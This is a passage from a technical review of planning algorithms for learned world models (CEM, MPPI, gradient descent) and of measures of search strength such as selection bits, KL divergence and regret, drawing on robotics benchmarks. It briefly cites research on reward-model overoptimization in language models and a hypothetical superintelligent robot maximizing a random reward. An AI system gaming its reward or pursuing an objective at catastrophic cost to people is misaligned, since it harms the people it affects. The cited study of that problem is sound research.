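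MPPI needs more samples at a low temperature, because the result depends on a few draws with unusually low cost. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, 2026) derives a worst-case bound in which the required number of samples grows in proportion to $\exp(C^2/\lambda^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature and $C$ is an upper limit on the cost. Lowering the temperature from $C/2$ to $C/4$ multiplies this bound by about 160,000. A high temperature needs fewer samples, but the average it estimates may not be a low-cost plan, because MPPI in effect trades cost against staying close to its proposal, and a higher temperature favors staying close.

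Lei and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated four-joint arm that had to move through a narrow passage, a problem with 20 unknown torques. With 5,000 samples, the sampling error generally rose as the temperature fell. The error shrank roughly as the inverse square root of the number of samples, and it was consistently smaller when they centered the proposal on a plan they knew to be good. Their theorem on approaching the optimum also assumes that the proposal gives some probability to every neighborhood of the best plan. A normal distribution meets this assumption, but the probability can be tiny, as in the slit example.

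Even if each plan converges, a robot that keeps replanning may not settle at its goal. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey, listed this as an open problem. Lei and colleagues have since proved that, under their assumptions, the system very probably enters a small region around its target within a finite time if the horizon is long enough, the temperature is low enough and there are enough samples. The proof assumes that the planner's model is exact, and it does not guarantee that the system stays in that region.

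### Gradient planning

CEM and MPPI need only the cost of each plan. A gradient planner also uses the fact that the predictor is a neural network, which means it can calculate how a small change in any action would change the cost. It works on one plan at a time:

1. Choose a starting plan, either at random or by reusing the previous one.
2. Run the predictor on it and compute the cost.
3. Propagate the cost backward through the rollout to get its slope with respect to each action.
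4. Move every action a small distance downhill, $a \leftarrow a - \eta \nabla c(a)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.

Each step gives information about all the unknowns at once, which is a large advantage when there are many of them, but that information covers only plans close to the current one.

The slope for an early action has to pass through every later step of the rollout. For a cost measured at the final state, the chain rule gives

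$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial a_t} = 2\,(\hat z_H - z_g)^{\top} J_H J_{H-1} \cdots J_{t+1} B_t, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial \hat z_s}{\partial \hat z_{s-1}}, \quad B_t = \frac{\partial \hat z_t}{\partial a_t}.$$

Each $J_s$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in one latent state affect the next. The product of many Jacobians becomes very large or very small unless their effects nearly cancel. In a six-step rollout, the first action's slope passes through five Jacobians. If each one multiplies the slope by 1.5, it grows about 7.6 times, and if each one halves it, about 3% is left. In a 30-step rollout, the same factors make the slope grow about 130,000 times or shrink to about two billionths of its original size.

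Exploding gradients make the plan jump around, while vanishing gradients leave the early actions almost unchanged. No single step size suits both early and late actions. Terver and colleagues argue that predictors like theirs tend to amplify differences at each step unless training prevents it. In their analysis, this amplification also makes prediction errors grow exponentially with the horizon.

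Even with well-scaled slopes, the result depends on where the search starts. Joseph and Bhatnagar note that local methods find the global optimum only if they start close to it or the problem is convex (roughly, the cost is shaped like a single bowl). In the two-valley problem, 99.86% of random starts lie below the slit. From there, every step moves toward 0 for any step size below 1.

Terver and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 after each of 500 steps to help the search escape local minima. Even if nothing pulled the plan back, that noise would typically move it by only about 0.07 in total. This may be enough to escape a very shallow local minimum, but not to move the plan from 0 to 3. Other gradient planners, such as GRASP, add noise to the intermediate states of the rollout instead.

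Flat regions also stop the search. If a planned path never touches the block in Push-T, a slightly different path usually won't either, so the slope contains no information about how to move the block. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) suspect that poor local minima and flat regions are one reason gradient planning has lagged behind CEM. When they trained a DINO-WM model further on deliberately difficult inputs, its cost became smoother and the region around the best plan became broader.

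### Real solutions and model mistakes

The slit could represent a real solution. In Push-T, the pusher misses the block if it is slightly out of position, so some good plans are surrounded by bad ones. In that case, a planner that missed the slit would get a worse result.

It could also be a mistake in the world model, such as an unusual action that the predictor wrongly connects to the goal. A planner does better if it misses such a mistake. None of the three methods can distinguish these cases. CEM and high-temperature MPPI favor wide valleys. This would protect against mistakes only if they tend to be narrower than real solutions.

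Agrawal and colleagues' other explanation for gradient planning's poor record is that it leads the search into regions where the model is wrong. In 50 PointMaze trials, gradient planning steadily lowered the predicted cost without bringing the agent closer to the goal, whereas CEM lowered both the predicted and the true cost.

### Four planners on the same world models

Terver and colleagues compared CEM with two gradient planners and with Nevergrad, a library of optimizers that do not use gradients. In all their tests, Nevergrad chose a relative of CEM that narrows its proposal more slowly. One gradient planner used plain gradient descent. The other used Adam, which adjusts the step size of each coordinate according to the recent size of its slope. With the DINO-WM model and a squared-distance cost, the results were as follows:

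| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 81.6 | 54.2 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Wall | 64.1 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Push-T | 66.0 | 47.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Metaworld, reach a point | 44.8 | 28.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Metaworld, reach around a wall | 35.1 | 27.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Robocasa, reach an object | 19.1 | 25.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Robocasa, place an object | 21.7 | 27.1 | 21.5 | 21.9 |
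| DROID | 39.4 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figures are success percentages, except for DROID, a set of real robot videos, where the figure is a score for how closely the planned actions match the recorded ones. Robocasa is a simulated kitchen.

The gradient planners did best where moving directly toward the goal works, and failed where the route is indirect. On Wall, some of their plans sent the agent into the wall beside the door. In other cases, an agent that started near the edge of the image moved to the edge and stopped, because the cost had a local minimum there.

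Poorly scaled gradients probably explain little of this. Adam should compensate for them at least partly, yet it did almost exactly as well as plain gradient descent on every task. The plans on Wall, PointMaze and Push-T were only six model steps long, so vanishing or exploding gradients could still matter at longer horizons.

Replanning may also have helped the gradient planners on Metaworld, where the planner executed three model steps at a time and then planned again, up to a limit of 100 actions. On Wall, PointMaze and Push-T, it executed one whole plan without replanning.

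Their advantage on Metaworld did not carry over to Terver and colleagues' best model. CEM reached the point in 58.2% of episodes and Adam in 55.3%, a gap well within the variation between training checkpoints. Which planner is stronger therefore depends on the shape of the model's cost function as well as on the algorithm.

More exploration can hurt planning. Nevergrad explores more than CEM but converges more slowly, which hurt its performance on Push-T, a task that requires precise actions. The comparison favors CEM, because the researchers tuned CEM's settings but left Nevergrad's at their defaults. Nevergrad still did slightly better than CEM on the Robocasa tasks.

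### Stalls that look like weak search

In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) investigated whether a robot that stops moving before it reaches its goal is stuck in a local minimum that a better search would escape. In their tasks, an agent pushed blocks of various shapes. Their main planner used gradient descent with a warm start, beginning each new search from the unexecuted part of the previous plan. It planned five model steps ahead, executed one and replanned, up to 30 times per episode.

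In 12 of 15 pushing settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block hardly moved over ten consecutive replanning steps. The model kept predicting progress during the stalls. For one T-shaped block, it predicted that each executed step would reduce the cost by more than the cost remaining at the end of a typical successful episode.

Lee and colleagues examined 101 of these stalls. At each one, they scored the planner's own plan, eight plans optimized from random starts, and 51 plans that moved in a straight line and then stopped. They computed each plan's cost twice, once from the model's predictions and once from the frames the simulator produced when it carried out the plan.

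Searching again from random starts found a plan with a lower predicted cost than the planner's own in only 5% to 11% of the stalls. The researchers found no search failures, which they defined as stalls where some simple plan was actually better than staying in place, the model ranked it as better, and the planner missed it. For the T-shaped block, the model overrated staying in place in 98% of the stalls. Even when a simple plan would have succeeded, the model never gave it a lower cost than staying.

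The planner made the problem permanent because the agent moved out and back to where it had started, so the next search began from nearly the same plan and situation and gave nearly the same answer. CEM, which draws new samples each time, kept the agent moving, but the block still stayed in place in 90% to 99% of the failures in the three settings tested.

Starting every gradient search from a new random plan broke the repetition. Without any change to the model, it had these effects on success:

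| Setting | Warm start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 53.3% | 66.0% |
| I-shaped block | 26.0% | 44.7% |
| Square block | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Standard Push-T | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| Medium maze, normal dynamics | 79.3% | 70.7% |
| Medium maze, light ball | 76.7% | 62.0% |
| Medium maze, strong damping | 68.7% | 55.3% |

The gains on the pushing tasks came mostly from moving the agent into a new situation, since random starts seldom found plans with a lower predicted cost. When the agent stalled, each decision was close to the best available under the model, judging by the plans Lee and colleagues tried, but a different planner with the same model and cost still avoided some of the failures. A higher success rate therefore isn't enough to show that a planner's search is stronger, in the sense of coming closer to the minimum of its cost.

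In the medium maze, the model predicted the cost of staying in place almost exactly. The agent stopped because it had reached a true local minimum of the planning objective. In at least 93% of the failures where it sat idle with normal dynamics or strong damping, none of the simple plans lowered the cost meaningfully, even in the simulator. Random starts worsened results in this maze. In a set of unfamiliar mazes, they raised success from 57.3% to 62.0%, while counting all five predicted states equally in the cost, instead of mainly the last ones, raised it to 72.0%.

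## How to measure the strength of a search

Lee and colleagues' random restarts raised the success rate without making the search stronger, so success rate can't measure the strength of a search. The alternatives are to measure how much work the planner does, how unlikely its result would be by chance, or how the result compares with the best plan available.

According to Yin and colleagues, the planner released with DINO-WM for Push-T runs the cross-entropy method (CEM) for 30 rounds. In each round, it draws 300 plans and refits its proposal distribution to the best 30. It therefore scores 9,000 plans, each with 50 coordinates, to make one decision.

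### Counting rollouts

The number of rollouts is easy to report and says roughly what a decision costs. It doesn't show how well the planner spent them.

DINO-WM's predictor takes actions in blocks of five. In the Push-T recordings, neighboring actions are similar, and 79% of the variance lies in the block averages. The released planner draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel, and one fifth of its sampling variance lies in the averages. Yin and colleagues show that if the cost depends linearly on the averages, one refit moves the plan 45% ($1/\sqrt5$) as far as it would if the planner drew one action per block and repeated it.

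A mixed search on a related model, DDP-WM, drew one action per block for the first 15 rounds and every action separately for the last 15. It solved 91.3% of Push-T tasks, compared with 87.3% for the released planner. Both used the same number of rollouts and ended in the same 50-coordinate space. The difference is only six episodes out of 150, but most of the other comparisons at equal budgets show a difference in the same direction.

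Counts are even less useful for comparing different methods. A gradient step needs one rollout plus a backward pass, and may achieve far more or far less than one random draw.

### Selection bits

In his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that ignores effort. It uses the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one achieved, and the score in bits is the base-two logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the score is 19.9 bits.

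The essay notes that one can score a plan in the same way, by comparing its expected utility with that of all possible plans. For a latent planner, the natural version uses the predicted cost. If $\hat a$ is the chosen plan and $q$ a baseline distribution over plans, its selection bits are

$$b(\hat a) = -\log_2 \Pr_{a \sim q}\left[\,c(a) \le c(\hat a)\,\right].$$

The best of 9,000 draws from $q$ lies on average in the top 1/9,001 of the baseline, which is about 13.1 bits. Each further bit requires doubling the number of draws.

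The main objection concerns the baseline. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what "a million random tries" means, and for a planner the answer changes the score a great deal. In the Push-T recordings, the block averages have a standard deviation of 0.89 in each coordinate. If the baseline draws every action independently, the average in a given coordinate is at least 0.89 in either direction 4.7% of the time. If it draws one action per block and repeats it, this happens 37% of the time. If a task could only be solved with averages that large in all ten coordinates, the same plan would score about 44 bits against the first baseline and 14 against the second.

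The number of bits also depends on how long the task is. *A universal score for optimizers* gives the example of an agent that picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its utility. Picking 8 once scores 1.7 bits. If the utilities are added, picking 8 twice scores 2.7 bits and picking it five times scores 5.1, although the agent only repeats the same choice. A planner with a longer horizon can gain bits in the same way.

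Another objection is that the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. Suppose three equally likely plans would leave a block 1, 2 and 50 cm from its goal. Choosing the middle one scores 0.58 bits, and it would still score 0.58 if the distances were 1, 49 and 50 cm. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from 2023, explores versions that account for the size of the differences. One measures every utility relative to the worst possible outcome, but it fails because adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push the score arbitrarily close to zero. Another, based on work by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities, but doubling all the utilities then doubles the difference in bits between two actions, even though the preferences stay the same.

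A large score can mean that the planner refined a plan that was already good enough. Near a smooth minimum in 50 dimensions, halving a plan's distance from it adds about 50 bits, even if the block ends up only slightly closer to its goal. The exact minimum usually scores infinitely many bits.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out difficulty. The commenter argued that finding the highest of many hills takes more power than climbing a single hill, even if both summits are equally improbable. A reply treated this as a question about effort, which depends on the kind of search, since one search may get stuck on a problem that another solves at once. That seems right, but it means that selection bits describe a result and not the ability of the program that found it.

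### KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two whole distributions. If a planner's chosen plans follow a distribution $p$ (over many runs with different random seeds, say), the divergence from the baseline is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right].$$

This measure is zero if the search leaves the distribution of plans unchanged. It is in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

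For the best of $n$ independent draws there is an exact formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the baseline that scores better than a given plan. That plan is $n(1-u)^{n-1}$ times as likely to be the winner as to be a single random draw, provided that ties never happen. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 9,000 draws this is 8.1 nats, or 11.7 bits. This is about 1.4 bits less than the 13.1 selection bits, because the best of 9,000 draws falls outside the top 1/9,000 about 37% of the time.

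In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula to study language models. They optimized answers against one reward model and scored them with a larger one that stood in for human judges. They compared best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n$ up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), to reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to improve either score by the same amount.

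Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-$n$ always draws from the original model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is suitable for tracking one method but not for comparing different ones. Changes unrelated to the reward raise KL without changing either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

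CEM also starts each round from the previous result, so the warning applies to it too. If its proposal has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in coordinate $i$, its divergence from a standard normal baseline is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \left( \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 - 1}{2} - \ln \sigma_i \right).$$

Suppose the proposal collapses to a standard deviation of 0.01 around its starting mean of zero. The formula gives 205 nats, or 296 bits, but the planner returns the mean, which is the plan it started with.

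Gao and colleagues also compared the methods at equal scores on the reward model being optimized, and the methods looked more alike. Planners that share a model and a task can be compared in the same way, using the predicted cost of the final plan. This comparison is direct, but it doesn't extend to another model, whose costs may be on a different scale.

### Does CEM apply 100 bits?

CEM uses its 9,000 rollouts in sequence, and a simple calculation suggests that this makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each refitted proposal reproduced the distribution of the elites exactly. After one round, every new draw would come from the top tenth of the original plans. After two rounds, it would come from the top hundredth, and after 30 rounds from the top $10^{-30}$. The total is

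$$30 \log_2 10 \approx 99.7 \text{ bits},$$

and matching it with independent draws would take about $10^{30}$ of them.

If 100 bits are spread evenly over 50 coordinates, each coordinate gets 2 bits, which is roughly enough to narrow it to a quarter of its starting range. So even this idealized search doesn't specify a plan very precisely.

The calculated number of bits also depends on how many plans the search keeps at each iteration. *Back to the Features* (2025) used DINO-WM's Push-T settings but kept the best 10 plans instead of the best 30. The same formula then gives $30 \log_2 30$, or 147 bits, for the same 9,000 rollouts, although the final plan is not necessarily better.

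A real refit does not reproduce the elites, because it fits a separate normal distribution to each coordinate from only 30 plans. Some new draws are worse than every elite and some are better, so the true figure can be above or below 100 bits.

The number of samples can overstate the strength of a search, as an artificial example with a single coordinate shows. The example assumes unlimited samples per round, a standard normal starting distribution and a cost that falls steadily in one direction. The first refit moves the mean by 1.75 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to 41% of its starting value. Each later round shifts and shrinks the distribution by the same proportions, so the plan stops about 2.98 initial standard deviations from the start. About one baseline draw in 700 is at least as good, so the strength of the search is 9.4 bits. Thirty rounds of CEM therefore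 achieve less than the best of 9,000 random draws.

When the cost depends on the sum of 50 coordinates, each coordinate contributes only slightly, so its spread hardly shrinks and the plan keeps moving for all 30 rounds. The plan ends up 47 standard deviations from the start in the direction of the sum, or 6.6 in each coordinate. The formula for selection bits gives almost 1,600 bits for this shift. A squared distance would not keep falling like that, but the example rules out 100 bits as a general upper limit. The number of bits the released planner applies on Push-T depends on the shape of its cost function, so someone has to measure it.

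### Measuring the finished plan

Gradient descent has no equivalent of "the best of 9,000" because the plans it visits are successive points on one path, not draws from a distribution. In the two-valley problem, the slope outside the slit is exactly $x$, so a single step of size 1 takes almost any starting plan to $x = 0$. Only the plans in the slit are better, and they make up 0.0044% of the baseline, so this step achieves 14.5 selection bits. On a flat part of the Push-T cost, 500 steps can fail to improve the plan.

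One can measure the strength of a search by scoring the plan it returns, regardless of how the planner found it. This involves drawing many plans from the stated baseline, running the predictor on each, and counting how many have a predicted cost at least as low as the returned plan's. The method works equally well for CEM, MPPI and gradient descent.

For good plans, simple counting gives only a lower bound. If none of 9,000 baseline draws matches the plan, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1 in 3,000 would, so the plan has at least 11.6 bits. A million draws without a match raise the bound to 18.3 bits. Confirming 100 bits this way would take too many draws to be feasible.

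*A universal score for optimizers* suggests sampling methods for rare events. One draws plans from a distribution $r$ that favors good plans, then corrects for the bias:

$$\Pr_{a \sim q}\left[c(a) \le c(\hat a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim r}\left[\frac{q(a)}{r(a)} \, \mathbf{1}\{c(a) \le c(\hat a)\}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The estimate is reliable only if $r$ covers all the regions where good plans lie. If $r$ were a narrow distribution around the wide valley, the samples would miss the slit, and the estimated number of bits would be too high. Measuring a strong search therefore requires another search at least as thorough.

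### Regret against the best plan

Regret is the gap between the chosen plan and the best one:

$$R(\hat a) = c(\hat a) - \min_a c(a).$$

The gap between the best possible score and the score of the planner's plan is zero only if the planner has found a best plan, so it is the measure closest to the assumption in the classical argument. It needs no baseline and takes into account how much the scores of plans differ.

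In the two-valley problem, regret and selection bits can disagree about which search did better:

| Search and result | Plans scored | Selection bits | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| CEM, settling in the wide valley | 9,000 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| Best of 9,000 random draws, slit missed (67% of runs) | 9,000 | about 12.7 | 1.0 |
| Best of 9,000 random draws, slit found (33% of runs) | 9,000 | about 15.5 | about 0.003 |

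In most runs, CEM gets more bits than random search, but random search has lower average regret because CEM almost never ends up in the slit.

Regret can't be measured exactly because nobody knows the minimum predicted cost of a 50-coordinate plan, but a known solution can give a lower bound. In one Push-T task, Jia and colleagues found that the model assigned the recorded solution a cost of 0.091, while the best of the 900 saved CEM candidates had a cost of 0.33. That candidate's regret was therefore at least 0.24. When the known solution has a higher predicted cost than the planner's choice, the comparison doesn't show how much further the search could have lowered the cost. This happened on Metaworld, where the known solutions had a typical predicted cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for CEM's choices, even though the known solutions worked.

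Since a planner with no regret on predicted cost can still choose a plan that fails, one can define regret on true cost instead. Jia and colleagues derived a bound for it. If a planner picks the cheapest of $N$ fixed candidates, and the prediction errors are independent of true cost, average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_{\text{real}}(\hat a)\right] - \min_a c_{\text{real}}(a) \le 2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

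The right-hand side is $8.5\sigma$ for 9,000 candidates and $9.2\sigma$ for 36,000, so the size of the errors matters much more than the number of candidates. The formula assumes a fixed set of candidates, but CEM chooses its later candidates according to their predicted costs, so the formula is only a guide to how CEM behaves.

It is easy to calculate the exact regret when a planner chooses from a small pool of candidates. In *pico-WAM* (2026), two models each choose a 12-step plan from the same 256 candidates, and a simulator shows what the chosen plans do. In one case, neither plan moved the block, and one had a lower true cost only because the agent finished closer to the block. A planner can choose a poor plan and still have little or no regret if every candidate in the pool is poor.

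### Scoring systems proposed in 2026

Newer proposals also use bits to measure much broader classes of system. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, score a system by how many bits it must be given to reconstruct a target, where fewer is better, under a fixed task distribution, interface and compute budget. Adding components such as search or retrieval reduced the number of bits needed in all five of their small experiments, which covered reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, question answering with retrieved documents and story compression.

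The idea applies quite directly to planners. If a planner's final proposal gives a known solution (within some tolerance) a probability of $2^{-20}$, specifying that solution takes about 20 bits. If the starting proposal gave it $2^{-60}$, the search has saved 40 bits. Unlike selection bits, this score has a fixed compute budget built in. But it would penalize a planner for finding a different plan that worked just as well, which could easily happen in a maze with two routes.

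*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent could influence its surroundings:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_\tau).$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S_\tau$ is the state $\tau$ steps later, and $I$ is their mutual information, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. Empowerment is zero if the actions change nothing, and 10 bits if the agent can bring about any of 1,024 distinguishable states at will. The proposed measure is empowerment divided by the energy the agent uses.

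Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whatever its goal. It describes how much a planner could affect if it searched well, but not how good the planner is. A robot arm has the same empowerment whether a careful search or a random number generator controls it.

### Predicted cost, true cost and influence

Selection on predicted cost, improvement in true cost and influence on the world can change independently of one another. Selection bits and regret on predicted cost describe the search inside the model. Improvement in true cost is how much better the executed plan does than some default:

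$$G = c_{\text{real}}(a_{\text{default}}) - c_{\text{real}}(\hat a).$$

Influence is how much the actions change, or could change, including things that the cost doesn't mention.

Jia and colleagues made CEM's search four times larger and compared the resulting reductions in predicted and true cost. With DINO-WM on Metaworld, the larger search reduced the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks. But tasks with larger reductions in predicted cost didn't tend to have larger reductions in true cost (the rank correlation was −0.10), and the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43. On Push-T, the same increase in search gave a correlation of 0.51, and successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96.

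The choice of default matters as much for true cost as the choice of baseline does for selection bits. In 90 short tasks in the Robocasa kitchen, CEM succeeded 75 times with one world model and 80 times with another. A robot that stood still succeeded 69 times, since most of the goals required little movement. The two planners therefore solved only 6 and 11 more tasks than doing nothing, though they might look impressive compared with a robot that moved at random.

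Improvement can also fall as influence rises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two humanoid robots that know nothing about what people want. The first is controlled by an untrained network, so it probably falls over and stays down. The second is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen reward, so it may rearrange the world in ways catastrophic for people. The second robot would score far more selection bits on its own objective and have far more influence on the world, but people would be much better off with the first.

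## How far planners fall short of the best available plan

Nobody can measure a planner's regret exactly, so researchers have estimated how many of its failures a better search would have avoided. The estimates range from none to more than four fifths, depending on the task and the world model.

### Search error and model error

Yin and colleagues took a distinction from research on machine translation. A failed task is a search error if another planner, given the same model, cost and search budget, would have solved it. Otherwise it is a model error. Let $F(P)$ be the share of tasks that planner $P$ fails, and $P_0$ the planner released with the model. Then

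$$E_{\text{model}} = \inf_P F(P), \qquad E_{\text{search}} = F(P_0) - E_{\text{model}},$$

where the infimum is the lowest failure rate that any planner could approach. Nobody can try every planner, but a single alternative $P_1$ already gives a lower bound:

$$E_{\text{search}} \ge F(P_0) - F(P_1).$$

If the released planner fails 10% of tasks and an alternative fails 6%, weak search accounts for at least 4 of the 10 percentage points. It may account for more, because a still better planner might exist.

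The definition has to limit what counts as a planner, because otherwise a hand-written controller could ignore the model and solve every task, and even a useless model would have no model error. Yin and colleagues allow only planners that choose plans using the costs or cost gradients the model provides within the budget, and that apply the same algorithm to every task.

Both terms are broader than they sound. Search error includes failures in which the planner chose a plan that the model overrates, if another planner would have avoided it. Model error includes failures caused by the cost function, even when every prediction is right.

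### One decision per block

The bound is informative only if the alternative planner finds plans that the released one misses. Yin and colleagues started from the observation that the released planner explores block averages weakly. Because it draws actions independently, only one fifth of its sampling variance goes to those averages.

Suppose each action in a block of $k$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Since the average contributes to all $k$ actions, its share of the block's total variance is

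$$\frac{k \cdot \sigma^2/k}{k\,\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

Refitting the proposal changes its means and variances, but the draws stay independent, so with blocks of five the share is one fifth in every round. Widening the proposal doesn't change the share either, because both parts grow by the same factor.

Yin and colleagues tested an alternative planner that draws one action per block and repeats it five times. They kept the released models, planning objective and number of rollouts. Across three world models on Push-T, Wall and PointMaze, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the 135 reported failures were therefore search errors. Allowing for chance, the 95% confidence lower bound is 38%.

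| Group | Episodes | Failures, released planner | Failures, one decision per block | Search error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| DINO-WM | 450 | 28 | 10 | 64% |
| DDP-WM | 450 | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| JEPA-WMs | 288 | 71 | 33 | 54% |

The first two rows split the episodes by task, and the other three split the same episodes by model. The new planner solved 98 episodes that the released planner had failed, but failed 24 that the released planner had solved.

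On Wall, switching planners removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while switching to DDP-WM's redesigned predictor removed only 2. Differences in success rate between world models tested with the same planner can therefore largely reflect how well that planner suits each model.

Replanning hides much of the shortfall. With DINO-WM and DDP-WM on Wall and PointMaze, the released planner was failing 179 of 600 episodes after one round of planning and execution, but only 33 after three. With one decision per block, failures fell from 110 to 6 over the same rounds. The 55% figure excludes every poor plan that a later round repaired.

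The released planner fell short partly because its search was too narrow. Its block averages start with a standard deviation of 0.45, whereas the alternative's start at 1. When Yin and colleagues started the alternative at 0.45 on DDP-WM, its failures rose from 18 to 44, more than the released planner's 36. When they widened the released planner's search so that its averages started at 1, its failures fell to 14. But the same change raised failures on JEPA-WMs from 71 to 99.

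A planner based on Nevergrad also did worse on one task when it made one decision per block. This planner executes the single sample with the lowest predicted cost, while CEM executes the mean of its elites. With JEPA-WMs, one decision per block raised the planner's successes from 35 to 54 out of 96 on Wall and from 75 to 90 on PointMaze, but lowered them from 52 to 34 on Push-T. Five identical actions add up to a large movement, and Push-T doesn't cap the size of an action.

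Yin and colleagues examined 24 of the Push-T tasks more closely:

| Planner and sampling | Median predicted cost | Median true cost | Movements outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, independent actions | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0% |
| CEM, one decision per block | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| Nevergrad, independent actions | 0.123 | 0.278 | 5.6% |
| Nevergrad, one decision per block | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

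The better sampling brought CEM closer to the minimum of its cost and improved the result. It led Nevergrad to movements that were absent from the model's training data and that the model scored far too favorably. Averaging the elites seems to have kept CEM from choosing such movements.

The gain was also smaller elsewhere. In 13 further settings with other world models, making one decision per block raised success in ten, but only one of those changes was statistically significant. It was on a U-shaped maze, where successes rose from 137 to 147 out of 150.

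### Perfect predictions and failed searches

Replacing the model's predictions with the truth removes prediction error altogether. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, did this with the LeWM planner. They kept its encoder, cost and budget of 9,000 rollouts, but ran every candidate in the simulator instead of the predictor. They also tried keeping the learned predictor and starting the search from a recorded action sequence whose start and goal resembled the current ones. The success rates over 600 episodes per task were:

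| Task | Learned predictions | Perfect predictions | Learned predictions, search started from a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87.7% | 85.5% | 98.2% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 88.3% |

Perfect predictions did not help on TwoRoom and removed only about a third of the failures on Cube. A better starting point helped more on both tasks, even with the imperfect model. Doubling the number of CEM rounds did not make up for a poor starting point.

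In 86 of the 87 TwoRoom failures and 127 of the 139 Cube failures with perfect prediction, no candidate in the recorded CEM populations would have reached the goal. When a population did contain a successful candidate, the cost ranked one first at least 95.6% of the time, so most of the failures came from the search rather than the cost.

When a population contained any candidates that reached the goal, about 93% to 95% of its candidates did. This suggests that the search had already narrowed when the populations were recorded. It might have found a good plan in an earlier round and then lost it, as CEM does in the two-valley problem.

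The recordings give the planner information that the model lacks, so Yin and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this method. The method can also mislead the search. On Reacher, a jointed-arm task, it lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%. The perfect-prediction test covers only two tasks, because the simulator did not reproduce contacts reliably enough in Push-T.

Gao, Han and colleagues also proved that a perfect model cannot guarantee success. In their construction, a plan is a point in an $m$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Its cost is 0 within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a hidden target and one fixed positive number everywhere else. The planner may score $n$ plans, in any order it likes, and then returns one. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube,

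$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le (n+1)\, c_m\, \varepsilon^m,$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions.

The proof uses the fact that every score is the same until a plan hits the target, so the planner could have listed its plans in advance. Each listed plan succeeds only if the target lies in the region within $\varepsilon$ of it, which has volume at most $c_m \varepsilon^m$. Adding these volumes over the $n$ scored plans and the returned plan gives the bound.

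With 10 unknowns and a radius of 0.25, a planner with 9,000 rollouts succeeds at most 2.2% of the time. With 50 unknowns, the bound is about $10^{-39}$. Real cost functions are clearly more helpful than this, since planners solve most Push-T tasks with 9,000 rollouts and 50 unknowns. Real cost functions usually slope toward better plans, but the theorem doesn't cover how often following that slope leads to the best one.

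### Costs that give no guidance

An unlimited search would also fail if the cost ranked the wrong plans first, which can happen with perfect predictions too. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a CEM planner on sixteen Metaworld tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead, executed one step and planned again. Its target was a state from an expert's demonstration, and it scored each plan by the smallest distance between the target and any state in the rollout.

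With the real simulator as its model, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead. When the target was twenty steps ahead, success fell to 41%. A learned world model achieved 40% at that distance, so perfect prediction was worth almost nothing there. (The two planners measured distance differently, one between physical positions and the other between latent states, so the comparison is approximate.)

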